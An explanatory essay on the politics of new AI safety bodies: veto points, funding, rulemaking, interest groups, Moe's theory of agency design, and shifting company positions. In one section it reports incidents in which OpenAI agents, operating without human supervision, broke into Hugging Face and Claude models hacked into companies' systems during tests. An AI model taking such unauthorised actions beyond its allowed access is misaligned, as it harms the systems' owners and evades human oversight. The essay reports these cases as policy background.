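# Opposition to New AI Safety Institutions and How Designers Plan for It

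## What an AI safety body is and where it can be blocked

An AI safety body is a public or publicly supervised organisation that evaluates, audits or regulates advanced AI systems. Governments began setting them up in November 2023, when the United Kingdom and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute at the time of an international AI safety summit in England. Japan, Canada, South Korea, India, Australia and the European Union, among others, have followed. These bodies deal mostly with frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models. Laws usually identify a frontier developer by the computing power it uses or by its revenue.

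New AI safety bodies meet resistance from companies, investors, politicians, and other parts of government. How much damage this resistance can do depends on the body's powers and the stage it has reached when opponents act.

### Four kinds of body

An evaluator tests AI models and reports what it finds, but it cannot order a company to hand over a model, change it or withdraw it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are both evaluators. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and has officially been called CAISSI since October 2026. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists the lack of regulatory powers as a shared feature of the British, American and Japanese institutes.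 NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists duties that include making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and helping industry write voluntary standards. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made such agreements in 2026, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and CAISI can now test their models before and after release.

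A regulator can compel companies to cooperate. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand documents and information from companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. It can also evaluate the models itself and call for corrective measures when a company breaks the rules or a model poses a serious systemic risk. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, so a developer with €20 billion in sales could be fined up to €600 million.

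An AI safety body can license private auditors instead of inspecting AI systems itself. California chose this approach on September 9, 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) and Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405), which gave the job to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, from January 2029 anyone in the state who audits an AI system's controls for compliance with state law must register with the agency, and auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work. Private auditors that have shown the agency their expertise in AI risks can also become independent verification organisations (IVOs), a voluntary rank above registration. Developers don't have to hire an IVO, but they have a legal incentive to, because if someone sues over harm from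 a model, the developer's audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. In CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued for outside auditors on the grounds that the public cannot expect an industry to evaluate itself.

A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. The standard American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which can fine or expel stockbrokers, while the Securities and Exchange Commission reviews its rules. Frontier AI developers have no comparable body so far, though there are proposals to copy FINRA. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but according to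 Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, his administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies. Such a pact cannot be enforced without a supervisor and penalties.

An opponent's best target depends on the body's powers. An evaluator that works by consent is badly hampered if a company withholds a model. A body that licenses auditors depends on developers having a reason to hire them. Fights over a regulator tend to be about its rules and often end in court.

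### The life of an invented body

Suppose a member of the US Congress proposes a Frontier Inspection Board, which could demand safety test results from frontier developers and fine those that refuse. The Board has to get past a series of veto points, which are stages at which one actor can stop or change a decision.

The draft bill goes to a committee first. The chair can kill it by never putting it on the agenda, which requires no vote or explanation. Opponents who can't block the bill this way can bargain over its text, because a sponsor short of votes will often give up some of the proposed body's powers to win them. Amendments at this stage can even remove the body entirely, as happened with California's SB 813. By January 2026 the bill had cleared two state Senate committees, by 10 to 0 and 5 to 2 according to California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), and it then provided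 for a state AI Standards and Safety Commission. The commission was still in the bill when California Assembly staff analysed it, but amendments on August 24 removed it. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, welcomed the removal but continued to oppose the rest of the bill.

The bill then goes to a vote. The House of Representatives can pass it with a simple majority. The Senate needs 60 of its 100 members to end debate on most bills, so 41 senators can block the Board.

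At the signature stage, one person can block a bill. The president can veto it, and Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Governors have a similar power over state bills. Governor Newsom of California vetoed a broader bill on frontier AI in 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill applied stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was deployed in high-risk settings.

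The Board now exists in law but has no money. It needs an appropriation, a periodic grant of funds that Congress normally makes every year, separately from the bill that created the Board. The subcommittee that drafts the relevant spending bill can leave the Board out or forbid it to spend on a particular task. Unless a majority puts the money back, the Board cannot work, even if nobody repeals the law that created it. CAISI gets $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

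The Board then needs a head, whom the president nominates and a majority of the Senate confirms. The president can keep the post vacant by nominating nobody, and the Senate can do so by voting no or never holding the vote. Heads of smaller units usually need no Senate vote, so they can be appointed and replaced more quickly. CAISI lost two directors within three months in 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

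Once the Board has a head, it can start rulemaking, in which an agency turns a statute's general duties into detailed, binding rules. If the statute requires "adequate testing", the rules must specify which tests, how often, and who sees the results. The AI Now Institute, a research group that in 2024 examined what an AI regulator might borrow from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes the usual route, in which the agency publishes a draft, takes public comments, and faces review by the courts. Companies with large legal and technical staffs can make good use of the comment period. A White House office can delay drafts of major rules. For a limited period, Congress can cancel a finished rule by simple majorities in both chambers, without the 60-vote hurdle, if the president signs. Rulemaking matters more when the statute leaves more undecided. SB 813 as enacted is only 1,669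 words long in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and it leaves the criteria for IVOs to the Government Operations Agency, which has until May 1, 2027 to publish them.

The Board's first enforcement case begins when a developer refuses its request for test results. The Board then needs the power to issue a subpoena and, ultimately, a court willing to enforce it. The Board's own head can also decide that the case isn't worth pursuing. Sometimes another office has to agree to act. California's agency can remove an auditor from its register, but for further penalties it refers the matter to the Attorney General or another authority. Even a successful case may change little. The AI Now Institute points out that the largest firms can treat penalties from existing US agencies as little more than a business expense.

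A developer, or a trade association on its behalf, can challenge a rule in court as soon as it has a concrete harm and a legal argument, and a single federal judge can suspend the rule while the case runs. Two recent Supreme Court decisions help challengers. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so judges now decide for themselves what the words mean. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a question of vast economic and political significance. An AI statute is rather exposed to both decisions because it has to leave some terms open to keep up with the technology, and challengers look for such terms.

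The last stage is renewal, which only some bodies face. If the Board's statute has an expiry date, supporters have to win the whole contest again, including the votes of 60 senators, while opponents only have to wait for the statute to lapse. Without an expiry date, opponents have to pass a repeal through the same obstacles that once worked in their favor.

Opponents can prevent the Board's creation through delay alone. Once the Board exists, delay protects it from repeal, but it is still vulnerable to delay whenever someone must act to fund it, appoint its head or, if required, renew it.

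A state version of the Board would go through much the same sequence in its own capital, but it would also face the danger of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Congress can preempt with an ordinary statute, and the state legislature that created the body gets no vote.

The Commerce Department set up CAISI without a statute of its own, so no bill had to be drafted, passed or signed. But this also means the executive branch can rename it or change its mission without asking Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for a law to make it a permanent unit of NIST, according to MeriTalk.

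### What opponents want

An opponent can try to prevent an AI safety body from being created, weaken it, or control it. Prevention is easiest before the body's founding document is signed. Efforts to weaken it more often work through the budget, the rules and the courts. Weakening suits a politician who does not want to be on record against AI safety, or a company that would like to be able to say it is regulated.

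Someone who wants to control the body, by contrast, wants it to work. Appointments matter most for gaining control, followed by money. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry gains influence over a body and uses it to benefit itself against the public interest. The AI Now Institute sees a risk of capture at the FDA, where fees from the companies under review pay for 65% of the work, according to one 2022 estimate. The agency negotiates the fees with industry for five years at a time and reports back to the companies on how it spent them. This gives the companies leverage, but it does not show that the FDA has approved a bad drug as a result.

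Politicians can also seek control, and the same step can look like support or a takeover. In November 2026 Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration would alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought the centre might gain prominence and perhaps funding. In CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

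A company's public position on a bill is therefore weak evidence of its aims. OpenAI supported both California laws and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements, as Xinhua reported. A company might do this because it wants a strong regulator, or because it would rather follow one set of national rules than fifty sets of state rules. Its later actions on the body's budget, staff and rules are better evidence.

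### Honest objections and home-made failures

People can oppose a safety body in good faith. BSA's members have a commercial interest in fewer audits, but its argument against SB 813 should be judged on its merits. BSA argued that California would be committing to its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, and that companies could end up under several inconsistent sets of rules. Like Newsom, the AI Now Institute objected to size thresholds, even though it wants AI regulation to have "teeth". It said the federal threshold of 10^26 computing operations for a model's training exempted every system then in use and overlooked the settings in which people use them. Araujo and colleagues collected further criticisms of the early institutes, including duplication of existing standards bodies and a closeness to industry that might affect their impartiality.

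Some bodies would fail even without opposition. One reason is a careless legal definition. The AI Now Institute notes that if the law covers every company that develops an AI system for internal use, Walmart counts as an AI company, and the regulator has to watch most of the economy. Another is a shortage of skilled people. The American institute had around a dozen staff in 2024, when the British one already had dozens of researchers. Such failures are hard to tell from sabotage afterward, because a body that opponents have deprived of resources also does inadequate work. These bodies also have to measure some things that nobody yet measures well. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, behave in the real world. A test that checks only whether an agent booked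 a flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

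## Who resists, and what each stands to lose

A rule can benefit a country as a whole and still fail in its legislature. The standard explanation, from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), is that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have a little.

A hypothetical safety rule would cost four AI firms $200 million each and give 100 million people a benefit worth $10 each. The public would gain $1 billion and the firms would lose $800 million, so the rule is worth having. But each firm could sensibly spend many millions to stop it, and four firms can easily agree on how to split the lobbying bill. A citizen who spends an afternoon writing to her senator gives up time worth more than $10. Her letter is very unlikely to decide the matter, and if the rule passes she gets her $10 whether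 she wrote or not. So she and every other citizen do best by leaving it to others.

The public can still have some influence. Voters may care about AI for reasons that have nothing to do with $10, and rich donors can pay for campaigning that ordinary beneficiaries won't. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from that month's midterm elections in which a majority said AI and data centers strongly influenced their vote. The public needs fewer lobbyists as long as voters care this much.

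Critics of regulation use Olson too. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the law professor Gregory Dickinson cites him for the opposite worry, that badly designed technology rules may bring large gains to the biggest firms, such as Google and Facebook, while spreading the cost thinly over everyone else. Much therefore depends on who actually bears a rule's costs and who benefits, which is how the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted regulatory fights in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980).

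| | A few gain a lot | Many gain a little |
|---|---|---|
| **A few pay a lot** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, as employers and unions do over labor law | Entrepreneurial politics: only the payers organise, so the law needs a champion and often a scandal, as with car safety in the 1960s |
| **Many pay a little** | Client politics: the gainers lobby almost unopposed, as when a licensed trade keeps newcomers out | Majoritarian politics: neither side has much reason to lobby, so parties and public opinion decide, as with old-age pensions |

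An AI safety body that regulates a handful of frontier developers belongs under entrepreneurial politics, because the burden falls on a few companies while everybody gains a little safety. That classification can change. If California's licensed auditors profit from their new market, they will become an organised group with a reason to defend it, and the politics will look more like employers against unions. If the rules mostly keep out future competitors, the body belongs under client politics, with the big developers as its clients. Many of the arguments below are really about which category applies.

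### Companies and investors

Frontier developers stand to lose time, secrecy and control over their releases. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, has proposed mandatory independent evaluations of leading developers' models and practices, and a law clarifying companies' liability for risks from models they never release, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*. These rules would cover work that developers mostly keep private. OpenAI and Anthropic are also preparing to sell shares to the public, as The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports, and investors may pay less for a company if a regulator can hold back its best product.

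AI developers disagree about regulation. Anthropic supported tighter rules while OpenAI was still resisting them and lobbying against some California bills, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*.

Start-ups worry about fixed costs. A safety audit that cost $2 million would take 0.01% of revenue from a developer with $20 billion in sales, but 20% from a start-up with $10 million. Venture investors would face this cost at many companies at once. A venture fund buys stakes in dozens of start-ups, expects most to fail and relies on a few huge successes, so anything that makes those successes rarer or later hurts the whole fund. Most start-ups train nothing near the frontier, so a law aimed at frontier developers would exempt them today, but their investors fear that it won't exempt them later.

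Some investors also object on principle to anyone having so much control over AI. The policy researcher Dean Ball says people of very different politics have argued this. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he lists the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Senator Ted Cruz and an academic who wants to dismantle "AI capitalism".

Open-weight developers stand to lose money and possibly the ability to release their models openly. They publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and adapt the model. Ball points out that people who have the weights can remove the safeguards, often with very little computing power, and that the developer usually can't monitor what they do next. A duty to watch for illicit requests, or to withdraw a dangerous model, may therefore amount to a ban for open-weight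 developers, while for a company that keeps its model on its own servers it is an expense.

Chipmakers sell more when developers train more, so they lose from anything that slows training. They also make the part of AI that governments can most easily control, because advanced chips are physical, scarce and hard to make, while software is easy to copy. Some proposals would add a small processor to each chip to track its location. Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, has so far fought mainly over exports, but that fight gives some idea of its influence. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues also relay a *New York Times* report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating one of Nvidia's customers for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers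 contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department, which also houses CAISI, says it followed proper procedure.

Trade associations are a formally organized version of Olson's small group, with their own offices and budgets. Members share the cost of lobbying, and a company can let the association oppose a popular bill without publicly opposing it itself. A member's public position may therefore differ from the lobbying its dues fund. The industry split publicly over SB 813, with the software association BSA opposing the bill's final version and OpenAI endorsing it.

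### The White House and the committee chairs

President Trump rescinded the previous administration's executive order on AI oversight soon after returning to office, and he has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. He can still veto legislation after the midterm elections. Democrats won 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, but they would need 67 and 290 to override a veto if everybody voted. A president also stands to lose some of his own power, because a regulator with statutory powers would make decisions that he can now settle directly with company executives.

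Officials who agree with a body's purpose may still resist it because it would take over part of their work. One example is a November 2026 dispute in Congress, although it concerned a new committee rather than an AI safety body. Each standing committee has a jurisdiction, meaning the subjects on which it receives bills, holds hearings and questions officials. AI affects most of these subjects, so many committees can each claim only part of it.

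In September Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee, a special panel that would coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). The idea became more serious once Democrats won the Senate and had to choose a majority leader. On November 19 Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both candidates, Chuck Schumer and Van Hollen, asking them to consider a select committee with "the power and resources" to keep up with the technology. He took care to say that it "could complement the work of our other relevant committees" (Hickenlooper, 2026). Van Hollen preferred a joint committee of both chambers, but he too promised that it would leave legislation to the existing committees.

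The assurances did not obviously work. Ron Wyden, the incoming chair of the Finance Committee, told reporters he would "want to see the specifics". Bernie Sanders, who expected to chair the health and labor committee, said AI had to be a priority however Democrats approached it, but did not endorse the idea. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, said taking the issue away from his committee and others "makes no sense". In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, had declined in October to rule out a select panel. According to Lau and colleagues, Semafor then reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. When Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer on December 1, he had still not said where he stood.

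The Semafor report is the only direct evidence that turf was the motive, and Lau and colleagues name no one in relaying it. Wyden's caution is what one would expect from any careful chair. Cruz also has a respectable argument, since the existing committees know the agencies and the companies. He told the same reporters that he hoped both parties could agree on catastrophic risk. Still, a chair would have something to lose. Zoe Lofgren, after 31 years in the House, was about to lead its Science Committee for the first time, and she had named AI as one of her three legislative priorities, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*. A powerful select committee could have taken many of the best hearings just as she became chair.

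Jeffries had handled this problem a year earlier by giving the rivals a share of control. When he set up a House Democratic commission on AI in December 2025, he made Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrats on the Science and the Energy and Commerce Committees, co-chairs by virtue of their positions, according to the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI and Innovation* (2025). He gave up fairly little by doing so, because a party commission cannot pass legislation. Designers of a real agency face a harder problem. Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim have backed a permanent AI safety board inside the Commerce Department. Putting it there has a political advantage, because the committees that oversee the department would probably keep their influence.

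### Critics who want more oversight

Jeffries's commission soon drew criticism from the other side. Sludge published *The Democrats' New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* (2025) on the day he announced the commission. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, objected in its *Letter to Jeffries on AI Commission Jan 26* (2026) to one leader's campaign donations from the technology industry, her financial interests in large technology firms and her family's ties to them. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) described the backlash as part of a wider split between Democrats who want to take on technology billionaires and those who want to work with them.

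These critics want government to control AI companies. They fear that a body friendly to the companies would let them write their own rules in a respectable setting, and that Congress would then consider the matter dealt with. Their precedent is the nine "AI Insight Forums" that Schumer held behind closed doors in 2023. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) recall in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the forums gave technology executives extraordinary access to senators. The report that followed recommended at least $32 billion in spending and, by their account, contained little about safeguards. Bills on deceptive election material, high-risk systems and personal data then failed despite support from both parties. Hickok and Rotenberg think the secrecy contributed, because neither the press nor the public could see why the bills mattered. Schumer blamed Republicans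 for walking away. Both explanations could be right, and the forums alone don't show how much the secrecy mattered.

Two days after the 2026 elections, more than 50 advocacy groups wrote to Schumer and Jeffries about who should chair the committees that deal with AI. They wanted chairs who would insist on binding rules, refuse to let federal law override stronger state protections, and take no money from the industry's super PACs, according to Bolden in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*. Donations and family ties do not prove that a politician will decide a case wrongly, but a sponsor of a safety body should not dismiss these groups, because they do much of the organising that Olson's 100 million citizens won't do for themselves.

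### The principled objections

People who expect to lose nothing personally also oppose AI safety bodies. Their arguments deserve an answer even when a lobbyist repeats them.

One argument is that regulation causes losses nobody sees, such as products that companies decide not to build. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that quality-adjusted prices for generative AI models have fallen by about 80% since 2023, and that the technical lead has passed between five or six companies, with another ten close behind. On this view, a body that slows each release would slow the competition that brought prices down. These figures show that there is a lot to lose, but not how much would be lost under any particular body, which varies enormously. An evaluator that tests a model alongside the developer's own staff may delay nothing, while a regulator that must approve the model first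 could delay its release by months. Rapid progress is also an argument for regulation. Ball expects an expensive capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, which means that users lose more from delay, but also that many more people gain access to dangerous capabilities.

Dickinson argues that lawmakers have repeatedly written rules before the science settled, ever since the printing press. Legislators have to guess where a technology is going. Once an agency has turned the guess into a rule, changing it is so slow and legally risky that the agency leaves it alone, which lawyers call ossification. Dickinson would rather rely on general law, which already forbids fraud and makes people pay for the harm they cause.

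There is good evidence for the first half of this argument. Ball describes how legislators set thresholds for frontier models before "reasoning" models arrived. Many of those thresholds would have missed the new models, which were plainly at the frontier, because much of their ability comes from extra training after the initial run. Ball proposes regulating the company instead of the model. The second half of the argument is weaker, because general law mostly acts after the harm. Ball asks what would happen if AI agents committed 10,000 successful frauds in a day. The police would have 10,000 cases, and the developer might have no duty to prevent the next 10,000. After a very large catastrophe, the developer might not have enough money to compensate the victims. Dickinson's argument also applies much less to an evaluator than to a regulator, since an evaluator writes no binding rules and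 its measurements can help settle the science.

Some opponents argue that because American rules bind American developers, every month of delay helps Chinese rivals, and that the country that loses the lead also loses its say over how safe the technology is. This is a serious objection if the lead is short and the delay long, but its supporters seldom say how long the delay would be. The competition is real. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, surprised the market in January 2025 with its R1 model. The US government also affects the lead in other ways. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that a Republican committee chair released. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. An administration that can consider such sales presumably thinks the American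 lead can survive some narrowing, so it would be odd if the lead couldn't also survive safety testing.

The entrenchment argument is that large AI developers stand to gain from regulation that burdens their smaller competitors. The R Street Institute draws on the economist Bruce Yandle, who observed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday liquor sales, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because the bans closed their legal competitors. In AI, the institute casts sincere safety advocates as the Baptists and the large developers as the bootleggers. It argues that large developers have the lawyers to handle complicated rules, and that officials depend on the developers' expertise to write them. Smaller firms pay proportionately more to comply, and firms that don't exist yet can't lobby. The institute prefers competing private bodies to a public regulator.

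This account of incentives is convincing, but it depends on rules that apply to smaller firms. A law that covers only the largest developers gives their small competitors an advantage. Designers also have to keep revising the threshold. Ball warns that today's frontier becomes ordinary in a few years, so a fixed threshold gradually covers companies it was never meant for. He also doubts that the technology industry has behaved like Yandle's bootleggers, because in recent decades it has very rarely lobbied for regulation to keep competitors out.

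Ball has a different objection to a central regulator. AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers, bankers, journalists and others, who together form some of the most powerful interest groups in the United States. Today each profession would have to fight AI separately, in its own area of law. If one agency had authority over all frontier AI, they could all lobby that agency. Lawyers could ask it to require that a licensed lawyer review any legal advice from an AI system, doctors could ask for the same in medicine, and each request would sound like a safety measure. Ball thinks these groups have every right to argue for their interests, but that elected legislators should decide such trade-offs openly instead of passing them to a supposedly technical body.

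This is probably the most original of the objections, and it is a good reason to define a body's job narrowly. A bar association could gain little from a body that may act only on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but a lot from one with a general power to make AI "safe and beneficial". However, Ball's own example of compulsory human review weakens the case against regulators specifically. It is a bill in the Nevada Senate, so a profession can evidently pursue this sort of protection without any AI agency. Ball accepts that such pressure will appear under any approach and claims only that a central regulator makes it worse.

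### Company positions after July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, while operating without human supervision. The same month, Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Entrepreneurial politics, as Wilson describes it, depends on scandals like these.

On September 9, the day Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, OpenAI switched to supporting mandatory AI safety rules. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". The company asked Congress for mandatory testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reports. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, also lists evaluation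 gates, which are tests a model must pass before its developer can offer it to users. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, some of which it had lobbied against, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

One thing a company can gain by supporting a regulator is a rule that binds its rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that thorough testing costs each of two developers $100 million, and that if neither tests, each expects to lose $300 million when something goes wrong. Both would be better off if both tested. But a developer that tests alone also loses $250 million in sales to its faster rival, for a total loss of $350 million, so it does better to skip the tests too. A rule that makes both test saves each of them $200 million. Voluntary promises can't do this reliably, because each developer gains by breaking its promise while the other keeps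 it. On this account, a company can want regulation for entirely selfish reasons and the public can still benefit.

AI companies could also gain in more self-interested ways. National rules might replace a patchwork of state ones. A company that has passed an official test could cite the result to a jury, or use it to reassure investors before a share sale. Critics close to the White House say the companies simply want rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors.

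This last charge only partly fits OpenAI's proposal. The company wants the rules to cover just the few firms that build the most powerful models and to leave open models unrestricted. If Congress followed this advice, many of OpenAI's cheaper competitors would escape the costs, but a required check before deployment would apply to OpenAI's own next model. The company also promised to keep supporting state laws until Congress acted, so it was not seeking only a single national rulebook. That promise does, however, put pressure on Congress to act.

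The California endorsements are weaker evidence of OpenAI's support for regulation than they seem. Governor Newsom signed two of the four bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on the day of OpenAI's announcement, when the legislature had already passed them and opposing them would have achieved little. The other two dealt with biological threats and chatbot protections for children, which are hard for an AI company to oppose publicly. The request to Congress could burden OpenAI much more, but nobody had yet written the law it called for, and the company could still seek changes to any part of it.

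## How opponents weaken a body while its law is being written

Opponents who can't stop a safety body can still help design it, because the legislators who supply the last few votes can ask for changes to its structure. The political scientist Terry Moe described this bargaining in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989). He argued that American agencies are often slow and clumsy because some of their designers wanted them that way and the rest feared what the next government would do with them.

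### Moe's bargain

Moe begins with a group that controls the government and knows it always will. Such a group would hire good experts, give them a clear goal and leave them alone, since it would have no reason to restrict people it had chosen itself.

Supporters of a new agency usually lack the votes to pass their bill alone, because American lawmaking has so many veto points, and opponents will trade votes for concessions. Opponents do best to ask for changes to the agency's structure, because a vote against safe products is embarrassing, while few voters will ever notice a clause about standards of evidence. They therefore ask for the agency to be placed in an unfriendly department, with long procedures, plenty of appeals, and several officials who must all agree before it can act.

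Winners may also lose the next election, and any freedom they gave a friendly agency head would then pass to a hostile one. They therefore write detailed rules, deadlines and rights to sue into the law, which constrain the friendly head too. Presidents complicate the bargain further because they want agencies they can direct and tend to resist independence.

Suppose a fictional Frontier Inspection Board has 54 supporters in the Senate and needs 60. Three senators offer their votes if the Board moves into the Commerce Department, and three more if it must prove a danger with "substantial evidence" before it acts. The supporters agree, but they worry about the next president, so they also require the Board to answer any citizen's petition within 30 days. The Board opens with twenty staff and receives 2,000 petitions. Senators on both sides helped cause this without intending to.

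Moe's real-world example was the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which Congress created in 1972. Business groups and the Nixon administration wanted to keep product safety inside the health department. Consumer groups wanted an independent agency and got one, with five commissioners serving seven-year terms. The commission sent its budget requests to Congress and the White House at the same time, and its senior staff had to wait a year after leaving before they could work for a manufacturer it regulated. Anyone could petition it for a new safety rule, and it had 120 days to respond.

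The same law made it very hard for the commission to set safety standards, its main job. It normally had to invite outsiders, called "offerors", to draft a standard before it could write one itself. It then had to make findings on the risk, the public's need for the product and the likely effect on the product's price, and defend them in court with substantial evidence. Its first standard under this procedure, for swimming pool slides, was not finished until 1976, and a federal appeals court struck down parts of it two years later. Congress abolished the offeror procedure in 1981 but also told the commission to rely on industry's voluntary standards wherever those were adequate.

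The offeror procedure was only partly sabotage, because it also let consumer groups draft standards. Consumers Union, which tests products for the public, drafted the one for lawn mowers. The commission also had little money, so it is hard to say how much its structure slowed it.

### Procedure as a leash

Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast explained burdensome procedures more charitably in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) and a second article in 1989. They thought legislators use these procedures to keep an agency faithful to the deal that created it.

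Legislators have a good reason to limit a new agency in the law that creates it. Suppose that, on a 0 to 10 scale of how strict AI testing should be, the House wants 4, the Senate wants 6, and they settle on 5. The agency then writes rules at 6. The House would like to pass a law that restores 5, but the Senate has what it wanted and refuses. Undoing the agency's move would take a majority in both chambers, so legislators have to prevent it in advance.

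Notice-and-comment procedures let legislators and their allies learn what an agency plans while they can still object. Rules about who takes part and what evidence counts favor the groups the law was supposed to help. The three authors called this stacking the deck. If it works, the agency keeps serving those groups even when their needs change, and Congress doesn't have to pass another law.

The two accounts differ on whom the designers fear. McCubbins and his colleagues think the legislators who made the deal fear the agency. Moe thinks the agency's supporters fear future governments, and that some of the people negotiating its design want it to fail. A long comment period could fit either account. But if McCubbins and his colleagues are right, a well-controlled agency should do roughly what its creators wanted, whereas Moe's bargain should produce an agency that keeps disappointing its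 own supporters. The early Consumer Product Safety Commission looks more like the agency Moe describes.

### The usual concessions

Most concessions are familiar from older agencies. Recent examples come from a federal proposal by U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They released a 269-page discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, in June 2026 and introduced its safety provisions in July as the *FRONTIER Act*.

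- Advisory status leaves the body to do the technical work while someone else decides. The July bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but only the Secretary of Commerce can order a developer to suspend a dangerous model. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary and may then ignore the advice.
- A host department with other goals can starve a body of attention. The Commerce Department exists largely to promote American business, and its leaders may not welcome a unit that restricts some of its most successful companies. A host does provide lawyers, offices and a payroll from the first day, which a new independent agency would need months to arrange.
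- High triggers keep the body from acting except in rare cases. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers incidents outside structured testing and systems that a company offers to others. The breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might well have missed the very incident that prompted it. Sponsors can evidently set a trigger too high without any help from opponents.
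- Heavy proof requirements make the body show more than it can know. The July bill requires the largest developers' auditors to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $50 billion in benefits a year and has a 4% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $40 billion, so the model passes, although over ten years the chance of disaster is about one in three. The auditor also has to estimate both numbers, and the developer knows more about each.
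- A missing deadline lets an official stop a law by doing nothing. Under the July bill, the largest developers must hire an IVO, or licensed auditor, within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that has room for the work. The bill sets no date for that first license. An Under Secretary who licensed nobody would suspend the duty indefinitely.
- A body without an appropriation exists only on paper. Many laws therefore authorise a sum, which means that they permit Congress to appropriate it later. An authorisation is not money, but House rules discourage spending that no law has authorised, so leaving it out gives opponents an easy objection.
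- A sunset clause makes a provision expire on a set date. It hurts whichever side has to find the votes again. The June draft would have suspended some state AI laws for three years, and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* defended the time limit as a way to force Congress to stay engaged. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the audit and transparency duties would expire as well, while Trahan's office described a sunset only for preemption.

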